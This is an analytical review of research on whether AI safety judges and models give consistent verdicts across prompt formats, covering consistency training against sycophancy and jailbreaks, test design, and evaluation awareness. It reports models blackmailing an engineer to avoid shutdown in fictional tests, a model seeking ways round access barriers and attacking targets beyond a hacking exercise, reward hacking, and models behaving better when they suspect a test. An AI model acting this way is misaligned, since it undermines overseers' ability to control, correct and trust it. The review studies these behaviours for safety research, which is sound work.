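| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to real ones. The largest excess from any single type of equivalent rewording was 10.4 points, for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. The lenient policy, by contrast, changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them correctly from unsafe to safe.

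They also criticise GPT-5.6 Sol because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases with equivalent wording. But about half of the cases were clear by design, and three of the five rewordings in the main test were equivalent, so flips spread evenly across cases and rewordings would give about 30%. The flips on clear cases are still a weakness, because a judge's random variation would ideally be limited to ambiguous cases, but they are not evidence that the wording affected GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts.

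The judges in this study seem much less rigid than those of Alloula and colleagues, probably partly because of the choice of cases. Human annotators had labelled each case by a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues chose their sample so that the two labels differed on about half of the cases. If the judges should therefore have changed roughly half of their verdicts, Claude Haiku and Gemini changed too few and the other three somewhat too many. The two studies also used different kinds of policy. Making a rule more lenient is a familiar request, while declaring all mentions of self-harm safe goes against what the judges learned in training.

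A clinic that uses a judge to check its assistant's messages could test the judge in the same way. Suppose the clinic decides that doctors may warn an employer when a patient operates heavy machinery. The judge should then change its verdict on the forklift driver but not on a patient who works at a desk. If the clinic rewords the policy without changing its meaning, both verdicts should stay the same.

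## Training a model to give the same verdict across formats

If a model permits the clinic's disclosure in one format and forbids it in another, its developer can try to remove the difference through consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike to inputs that differ only in something irrelevant. Most methods need no list of correct answers, because they use the model's own answer to one version of a question as the standard for the others. This saves the work of preparing correct answers, but it can spread a bad answer to the other versions as easily as a good one.

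### Four methods and one training pair

Suppose the model answers "No" when someone asks whether the clinic's assistant may tell the employer, but "Yes" when the same question begins "I'm the doctor, and I think we may". These two prompts make a training pair. The first is the plain question, and the second adds a cue, which is text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it.

The simplest method is to vary the formats in the training data:

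1. The developer decides the verdict, here that the assistant may not tell.
2. It writes the case in many formats, such as with the doctor's opinion, as a negated question, and as an A/B choice in both orders.
3. It works out the reply that expresses the verdict in each format: "No", "Yes", "B" and "A".
4. It trains the model to make those replies more probable.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, to make a model's answers more consistent. The method groups versions of a question that have different option orders and labels, compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group, and adds a reward for agreement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require correct answers for training. It measures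 how much a model's choices change when the options are reordered, and trains the model to reduce that change.

Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, which James Chua and colleagues devised in 2024, also leaves the verdict to the model:

1. The developer asks the model the plain question and saves its answer, "No".
2. It adds the doctor's opinion to the question.
3. It trains the model to give the saved answer to the longer question.

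Training reduces the loss −Σ log *p*(*yₜ*), summed over the tokens of the saved answer, where *p*(*yₜ*) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the longer question and the answer so far. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. When the second version is an A/B choice, the developer must first convert the saved "No" to "B".

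Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which matches what happens inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. ACT minimises the average, over layers *l* and token positions *t*, of

‖*h*(*t*, *l*, longer question) − *h*₀(*t*, *l*, plain question)‖²,

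where *h* stands for the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, here the clinic's question itself, because matching every position proved unstable. To check that the idea could work, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from plain questions into a small Gemma model while it read questions with a wrong suggestion. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

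ACT does not suit every change of format. When the clinic's A/B options swap places, the reply must change from B to A, so the activations just before the reply have to differ. Training them to match would push the model to give the same letter both times.

BCT trains on answers that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write a new answer to the longer question at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain question and gives a probability to each token of that answer. Training then reduces

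log *p*(*yₜ* | longer question) − log *p*₀(*yₜ* | plain question),

where *p* belongs to the current model and *p*₀ to the frozen copy. Suppose the current model answers "Yes", to which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives 0.2. The difference is log 3, or 1.10, so training makes "Yes" less likely. If it answers "No" instead, the difference is log(0.4 / 0.8), or −0.69, and training makes "No" more likely. The corrections therefore apply to mistakes the model currently makes.

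### Results on opinions and attacks

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to help with a request it would otherwise refuse. Irpan and colleagues trained five models separately for each problem. For jailbreaks, they used only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. The table shows how often each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion on exam questions, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on one test set.

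| Model | Resisted, before | BCT | ACT | Attacks succeeded, before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

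The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT was far better against attacks. BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On 105 requests that only look harmful, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but they did not try it.

Training on the model's own answers makes the data easier to update. If the clinic changes its policy on warning employers, the developer can update the model and generate new answers instead of rewriting a dataset. Answers from an older model can also reduce accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against sycophancy with answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on the exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT.

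In the study by Han and colleagues, three open models gave in to a user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after training on fixed answers, and 8.1% after on-policy training. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Against two Qwen models, the attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of harmful requests when the Qwen models had been trained on fixed answers, and on 0% and 1% when they had been trained on-policy. Training on fixed answers to resist attacks did the most damage to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, cutting its accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability. On-policy training preserved much more of that accuracy. It needs more computing power, however, because the model must keep writing new answers.

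These studies mostly train and test on the same problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the benefits carry over to other problems. It compares BCT and ACT with two methods that match other internal quantities: attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the intermediate values of the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The table shows the results of training Gemma 3 27B on one problem and testing it on others. Sycophancy is relative to the model before consistency training, and the frustration score is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of replies after repeated rejections.

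| Training | Sycophancy | Attacks succeeded | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy (MLP matching) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Against attacks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against attacks more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. But training against frustration raised the success rate of attacks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

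Training with BCT against attacks did not lower their success rate here, whereas Irpan and colleagues used BCT to cut it from 76% to 11% on a model of the same family and size. The result evidently depends a good deal on the training data and settings. Each row also comes from a single method on a single model, so the pattern of transfer could differ with other methods or models.

### What a model learns to ignore

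A doctor's opinion about the clinic's case may be informative, so training would ideally teach the model to resist a mistaken opinion while still listening to a correct one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, which rewards a model for choosing the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it.

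All four methods made the models follow suggestions less, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This isn't surprising, since the training rewards ignoring all suggestions, and 80% of the suggestions in the training data were wrong. In a clinic where the doctors' suggestions are usually right, a model trained this way could give worse verdicts than before and still pass every test that uses only wrong suggestions.

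The position of the suggestion also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training BCT with suggestions in several positions made the method work on suggestions at the end too, but halved BCT's effect on Llama when the suggestion came first.

As a side effect, rate matching left Gemma answering D on 54% of questions when the prompt suggested no answer. A model that favours D will resist most suggestions of A, B or C, so this label bias can make it look less suggestible.

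A developer can try to avoid teaching a model to ignore too much by first sorting training pairs by whether the difference between the prompts matters. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They used rules drawn up with experts to label whether each pair should get the same answer, should get different answers, or could get either. In their main experiments, they trained a small Qwen model only on pairs that should get the same answer. The clinic's question, asked once about a male patient and once about a female patient, would form such a pair, but a question about epilepsy medicine during pregnancy would not.

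Demir and colleagues compared several training goals. One was to match the model's next-token probabilities across the two prompts. This worked well on forced-choice tests but much less well on free answers, where the model still inserted remarks about race or gender. Their best method used a reward model, which scores the quality of replies, and penalised differences between the average scores of the two sets of replies. The reward model's scores could depend on the patient's gender, so they swapped words such as "he" and "she" and scored both sets under the same prompt.

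No method removed the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning for helpfulness had increased the differences between groups, and the new methods only slowed that increase. The comparison also suggests that training the clinic's assistant on A/B choices may make those choices more consistent without doing the same for its letters and advice.

### When consistency makes a fault worse

The methods so far assume that the model's answer to the plain question is a good one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what happens when the model itself is faulty. They built 108 deliberately flawed models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

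- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task;
- emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that arises from narrow training, for example on risky financial advice;
- spurious correlations, such as guessing a restaurant's rating from whether a review mentions the ambience;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The other five trained the faulty model on its own answers, for example after choosing the answer it was most confident in or having it revise its draft. The table shows how often each fault became less common across all seven methods, and the average change with BCT and ACT.

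| Fault | Runs in which it fell | BCT (points) | ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% of 173 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

One of the seven methods, multi-view consistency, enforces agreement across answer formats. The model answers each question once plainly, once with step-by-step reasoning, and once as structured data (JSON). An example stays in the training set only if the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others. If the clinic's assistant says "No" plainly and after reasoning but "permitted" in JSON, the "No" stays. But a mistaken "Yes" in all three formats would also stay. The method reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of its runs, but it raised sycophancy more often than it lowered it. Africa and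 Mani measured the faults and general abilities, not the flip rate, so their results don't show whether the verdicts became steadier.

Africa and Mani hypothesize that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Sycophancy follows much the same template every time, while reward hacking takes many forms. In their comparison, the training answers generated by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

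They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. In the first case, generating more answers makes the fault even more common.

Suppose half of the clinic assistant's answers to a doctor get a high confidence score, and 60% of those merely echo the doctor's opinion. Of the low-scoring answers, 20% do. An answer picked at random echoes the doctor 40% of the time. The best of *k* answers has a low score only if all of them do, so it echoes the doctor with probability

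0.6 × (1 − 0.5*ᵏ*) + 0.2 × 0.5*ᵏ* = 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5*ᵏ*.

This gives 50% for two answers and 57.5% for four. If the 60% and 20% were swapped, the best of four would echo the doctor only 22.5% of the time.

In most of the experiments, however, the fault was about equally common at every score, so selection should have had little effect. Training on a single answer without selection reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani therefore think the main cause is a general shift in the text the model trains on, though they leave a full explanation as an open question. Sycophancy seems to be a partial exception. It barely changed when the models trained on their own most likely answers (−0.7 points), but rose by 4.2 points when they selected confident answers and by 7.8 when they revised drafts.

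The training also affected refusals. On a test of harmful requests, the flawed models' average score for harmful help rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the fault the training targeted would have missed this increase.

These results need not contradict those of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the fact that Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave good answers to plain questions. Among Africa and Mani's Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in those without assistant training but hardly changed in those with it (−0.2). The explanation fits BCT less well. In their example of a sycophancy pair, the plain question just asks for a calculation and contains no opinion to agree with, so it is unclear why copying its answer should make a model more sycophantic.

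### Choosing what the model should agree with

A developer can respond to this objection by choosing the target more carefully. Irpan and colleagues trained on the attacked version of a request only if the model had refused the plain version. For the clinic, a doctor could review the assistant's answers and discard the bad ones before training. Training for agreement then extends a good verdict from one format to others, but the developer needs another way to establish that the verdict is good.

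A more capable model is not necessarily a better source of targets. Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the training answers for a reward-hacking model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Answers from the original assistant version of that model reduced the fault further, but answers from the stronger 70B version made the training less effective. Gupta and colleagues used answer keys to correct or discard BCT's wrong targets, but this did not solve the problem of useful suggestions. The models stayed more responsive to correct suggestions but also followed more wrong ones.

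Pres and colleagues recommend optimising consistency together with an outside standard, such as correct answers or human ratings. Otherwise, training can produce a trivially consistent model, such as one that forbids every disclosure.

For example, suppose the assistant should permit disclosure in half of a set of dilemmas, and its training score is

accuracy − λ × flip rate,

where λ sets the weight of consistency. A model that always forbids disclosure has 50% accuracy and no flips, so it scores 0.50. Another has 90% accuracy and a flip rate of 15%. With λ = 1 it scores 0.75 and wins, but with λ = 3 it scores 0.45 and loses. An outside standard therefore helps only if the developer doesn't let consistency outweigh it.

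Gupta and colleagues describe an approach of this kind by Wang and others, who used suggestions that were right half the time. They rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and their models kept performing well when it was right. This approach is harder to use for the clinic's question, which has no answer key, though a developer could use cases on which doctors agree.

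Africa and Mani also recommend reducing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and checking for faults again afterwards. The second check should include problems the training did not target. In Gautam and colleagues' experiment, a model improved greatly on frustration but became much easier to attack, so a check on frustration alone would have missed the second change.

### Teaching reasons and character

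Instead of training on pairs of formats, a developer can try to give the model a value and hope that steadiness follows. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes one procedure:

1. The developer writes a constitution, which describes a character in words. For the clinic's assistant it might include "I keep patients' confidences unless someone is in serious danger".
2. It generates pairs of preferred and rejected replies and trains the model toward the preferred ones.
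3. The model writes about its own character, and the developer trains it on that text.

The researchers did this for 11 personas on three small open models. A description like the clinic's doesn't mention option order or labels, so a model that learned it properly should treat A/B and B/A the same. But the training replies have a format too, so the model could learn to show the character only in ordinary conversation.

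Anthropic's work offers some evidence that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than giving it examples alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to those responses cut it to 3%. ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that in another test, training on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

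The experiment most relevant to format trained a model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The test required the model to act rather than advise, so the training apparently carried over from one kind of verdict to another. Anthropic's post, which MarketNews reprinted, reports that after training that imitated the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models.

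The reasons a model is given can also determine what it learns from the same examples. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that attributed the same cheese preferences to one of two values, then on identical examples of those preferences. The models went on to apply the value they had read about to subjects such as art and transport. Likewise, ten verdicts against disclosure could teach the clinic's assistant to value confidentiality or to avoid legal trouble, depending on the reasons given. Its verdict on a patient who has consented to disclosure might depend on which it learned.

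None of these experiments asked the same question in several formats. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, come closest. They had a model argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged better. The training did not directly reward consistent choices, but the model's choices became more decisive and no longer depended on the order of the options. The model remained sycophantic, though, and reframing a case could still change its judgment. Learning to argue better may have given the model stronger preferences, which would outweigh a small effect of option order but could still change when the wording supplies a new argument.

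*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In all three families, models trained on reasoning that justified each safety decision computed refusal in a distinct way internally. But no method simultaneously spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability and left refusals easy to correct with small edits.

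### The formats that researchers have trained on

The studies above cover some changes of format much better than others.

| Difference between the two versions | Direct training |
|---|---|
| The user states an opinion | Irpan and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Gautam and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues |
| An attack accompanies a harmful request | Irpan and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Gautam and colleagues |
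| Plain, step-by-step or JSON answers | Africa and Mani |
| Option order and labels in multiple-choice questions | *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* |
| Option order and labels in safety questions | None of these studies |
| Negation or a new narrator | None of these studies |

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) comes closest to direct evidence on refusals. It trains reasoning models to make the same safety decision when the prompt's template changes. This made refusals of harmful requests more robust to formatting and cut false refusals to 33.7%, from 48.7% with standard fine-tuning. However, changing the template around a whole request is different from reordering the answers to a safety question.

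Training a model to resist users' opinions probably won't make its verdicts consistent across formats. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the training helped less with kinds of cue the models had not seen in training, including misleading few-shot examples. If a model doesn't reliably resist the same opinion in a new position, there is little reason to expect it to ignore a new option order.

Changes to the labels or order of the answer options should be among the easiest to train on. A program can make these changes and update the correct answer automatically, and hardly anyone thinks they should affect the verdict. Pairs of questions that differ in narrator or moral wording are harder to produce, because someone must first decide whether both versions deserve the same verdict.

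## Testing steadiness across formats as a trait of character

Suppose a developer trains the clinic's assistant for consistency, and its flip rate falls almost to zero. The assistant may now value confidentiality, or it may have learned a habit, such as forbidding every disclosure that involves a diagnosis. The flip rate is the same either way, so a tester who wants to tell them apart needs questions on which the value and the habit lead to different answers.

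### Building the test

A tester could proceed in this order:

1. Write the cases and fix their facts. Include some on which doctors agree and some that are close.
2. Ask each case at least ten times in the same format, to measure the noise floor.
3. List the changes of format, and write down how each should change the reply, if at all.
4. Give every case a twin in which one small change of fact should reverse the verdict, and ask the twin in all the same formats.
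5. Keep some of the formats out of the model's training.
6. Report the average result, the spread across formats, and the result in the worst format.

The tester should write down the expected replies before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to explain a failure as a sensible response to the format.

Format affects close cases most, but it is hard to know in advance which cases are close for a particular model. One way to find them is to change a fact gradually, such as the time since the patient's last seizure. Suppose the assistant permits disclosure up to nine months after a seizure when "may tell" is option A, but only up to three months when it is option B. The verdict then depends on the order of the options for every patient whose last seizure was three to nine months ago, which is easier for a clinic to understand than a flip rate.

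New formats matter because training may not carry over to them, as Gupta and colleagues found when they moved a suggestion to the end of the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests, built after the company had finished training the model, in which Astra meets a barrier during office work. Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal of a command, but it looked for a way round barriers such as access errors in 19% of runs. The two situations differ in more than format, but averaging their results would hide the worse one, just as averaging across formats would.

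A tester should rerun the format with the lowest score before concluding that the format caused the errors, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question, whatever the format. With 100 questions per format, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. If there are 20 formats, the lowest score will average about 84%.

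### Small changes of fact

A model that always refuses gives the same verdict in every format, so each case needs a second version with the opposite correct verdict. In the original case, the assistant may not tell the employer, because the patient works at a desk and has not agreed to the disclosure. In the second version, the assistant may tell the employer because the patient has asked the clinic to do so.

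The table compares three hypothetical models on 100 such pairs, each in two formats. The discerning model has a 97% chance of getting each verdict right, and the unsteady model has a 75% chance. Their errors are independent. The rigid model always forbids disclosure.

| Result | Steady and discerning | Steady and rigid | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Verdict flips with the format | 6% | 0% | 38% |
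| Both verdicts right when the fact changes | 94% | 0% | 56% |
| All four verdicts right | 89% | 0% | 32% |

The rigid model ranks first on flip rate alone. Averaging its steadiness (100%) with its response to the fact (0%) would still give it 50%, not far behind the unsteady model's 59%. The last row is a better overall score because steadiness across formats can't make up for ignoring the facts.

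Some pairs should go from "may tell" to "may not tell", because otherwise a model that becomes more permissive whenever the text gets longer could pass. Some should also include a request for the assistant to write the letter, since *SameFact* found that models respond less to a decisive fact when they act than when they judge.

The same OpenAI system card reports a comparison of this kind that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra clearly responded to the rule, but a test of steadiness would also vary the rule's wording and placement.

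Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept each case fixed and changed only how the model learned a person's gender and race. They used 100 everyday dilemmas in which one option was better for that person. The prompt either stated the person's gender and race or gave a logic puzzle from which the model could work them out. A third version left them out as a baseline. With the hardest puzzles, models abandoned the option that favoured the person 4.4 percentage points more often than when the prompt stated gender and race directly, but switched toward that option only 0.9 points more often. The models solved at least 91% of these puzzles, and the shift remained when Shafiei and colleagues counted only the solved ones.

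They call this performative compliance, meaning that a model is fairer when the question looks like a fairness test. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A logic puzzle looks at least as much like a test as a label does, and solving one adds text and work that could affect the decision. Giving models the plain label together with an unrelated puzzle would help separate these effects. The shift also went the other way in three of the 13 models in the main analysis, including GPT-4o.

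### Separating values from methods

Psychologists have long faced the problem that a score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. To address this, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and examine the correlations between all the scores.

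Suppose a tester scores 40 models on how strongly they protect confidentiality and how strongly they protect honesty, using both A/B choices and free answers. The table gives invented correlations between these scores across the models.

| Scores compared | If they reflect values | If they reflect habits of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, same format, asked again | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same value, different formats | 0.65 | 0.20 |
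| Different values, same format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Different values, different formats | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske required the correlations in the second row to be well above zero and higher than those in the two rows below. In the right-hand column, models that score high on confidentiality also score high on honesty, but only when the format is the same. The scores then mostly measure how models answer A/B questions. Asking again in the same format would not reveal this, because the first row is the same in both columns. Meyer and colleagues found a similar problem in personality questionnaires.

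The formats must not share a bias. If one judge model scores the answers in both formats, for example, its bias can make the results agree. Models from one company may also be too similar to count as separate cases. The matrix shows whether a test measures a value across models in general, so a clinic that uses one assistant still needs to examine that assistant case by case.

### How well one format predicts the others

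Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is useful for a single model. It divides the variation in a set of scores by source. The table gives invented percentages of runs in which the clinic's assistant forbids disclosure.

| Patient | A/B choice | Yes/no question | Free answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a desk | 84 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Cooks in a restaurant | 78 | 62 | 46 | 62 |
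| Drives a forklift, no recent seizure | 54 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Drives a forklift, had a seizure at work | 24 | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

The calculation starts with three mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary:

- between cases, 3 × (30² + 12² + 12² + 30²) / 3 = 2,088, from the differences between the row averages and 50;
- between formats, 4 × (10² + 0² + 10²) / 2 = 400, from the differences between the column averages and 50;
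- left over, 8 × 6² / 6 = 48, because eight of the twelve scores differ by 6 from what their row and column averages predict.

The leftover variation also inflates the other two figures, so the tester subtracts it. The variance due to cases is (2,088 − 48) / 3 = 680, and the variance due to formats is (400 − 48) / 4 = 88. With *n* formats, the generalizability coefficient is

680 / (680 + 48/*n*),

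which is 0.93 for a single format. It is high because all three formats rank the patients in nearly the same order. But it ignores the fact that the assistant forbids disclosure 20 points more often in A/B choices than in free answers. A clinic cares about that, because it needs a verdict on each patient, not a ranking. A related measure, the index of dependability, includes the variance due to formats:

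680 / (680 + (88 + 48)/*n*).

This gives 0.83 for one format and 0.94 for the average of three.

Even these figures can make a model look steadier than it is. In two of the four cases, the cook and the forklift driver without a recent seizure, the more likely verdict depends on the format. A tester could raise the coefficient by adding very clear cases, which would increase the variance due to cases without making the verdicts on close ones steadier. Four cases are far too few for a real estimate, but the same problem can occur with 400. The worst format and the close cases therefore need separate figures.

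### When the format gives the test away

A model could be steady in every format the tester tries because it recognises all of them as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This became widely known in October 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed it was being tested. The model told the testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

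Small models seem to rely heavily on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models whether prompts came from tests or real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple choice, or artificial details, such as made-up websites. In models with about 12 billion parameters or more, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the question. The models may not have actually relied on the reasons they gave.

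Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose. Earlier researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. Devbunova trained one probe this way on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and another on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

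| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests in conversational form | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect exam format. The other probe did much better, but its conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so it may have learned the style of that collection. Neither probe classified any prompts from two well-known sets of harmful requests as tests. So a multiple-choice safety test may look much more like a test to this model than a harmful request in plain prose does.

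Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same problem when they asked models directly. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on ordinary data but 0.491 on Devbunova's data, where format was no longer a clue to the answer. The best model tested on Devbunova's data scored 0.622.

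A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, and when it does, it may behave better or worse. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told the situation was real. If the models behaved well only because they were being tested, they should have complied most often when told the situation was real. Both additions may have made them more careful.

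Compliance can also vary with the purpose a model's reasoning attributes to a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability than when it described a test of its limits. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

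Recent system cards suggest that frontier models often suspect a test. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the figure for Astra was 41 to 51%, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. But when OpenAI left out the coding tasks on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its improvement on the coding tasks doesn't seem to depend on openly suspecting a test.

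A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized". In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write code slightly differently in test-like settings. When they removed every detectable mention of a test from its reasoning, a 7-point difference in its code remained. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Sonnet then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that suspecting a test had been restraining it, but weakening those features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

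None of these results from frontier models shows that the models recognized a test by its list of options. The evidence about format comes mostly from small models, and Singh and Chaudhary's results suggest that larger ones rely more on context. Replacing A/B questions with free-response ones may therefore not be enough to disguise a test.

A tester can use Devbunova's design to find out whether the question's format or its setting matters. The tester would ask the clinic's question as an A/B choice and as a chat message, and would try each version both in an obvious test and in the clinic's real software. The table gives two invented sets of results, as percentages of runs in which the model forbids disclosure.

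| Setting | Model that responds to format | Model that responds to tests |
|---|---|---|
| A/B choice, obvious test | 90% | 90% |
| A/B choice, real software | 88% | 71% |
| Chat message, obvious test | 72% | 89% |
| Chat message, real software | 70% | 70% |

A tester who compared only A/B questions in a test with chat messages in real use would find the same 20-point difference in both models. Comparing all four settings shows that the left-hand model has a format problem and the right-hand one behaves differently when tested.

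### Faults that return in another format

A model can also pass because the test leaves out the format in which it fails. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow harmful training data. They tried three remedies, including mixing in good examples and training on good examples afterwards. The remedies reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on the usual test questions, but it returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data, even in an apparently innocent way such as the requested answer format.

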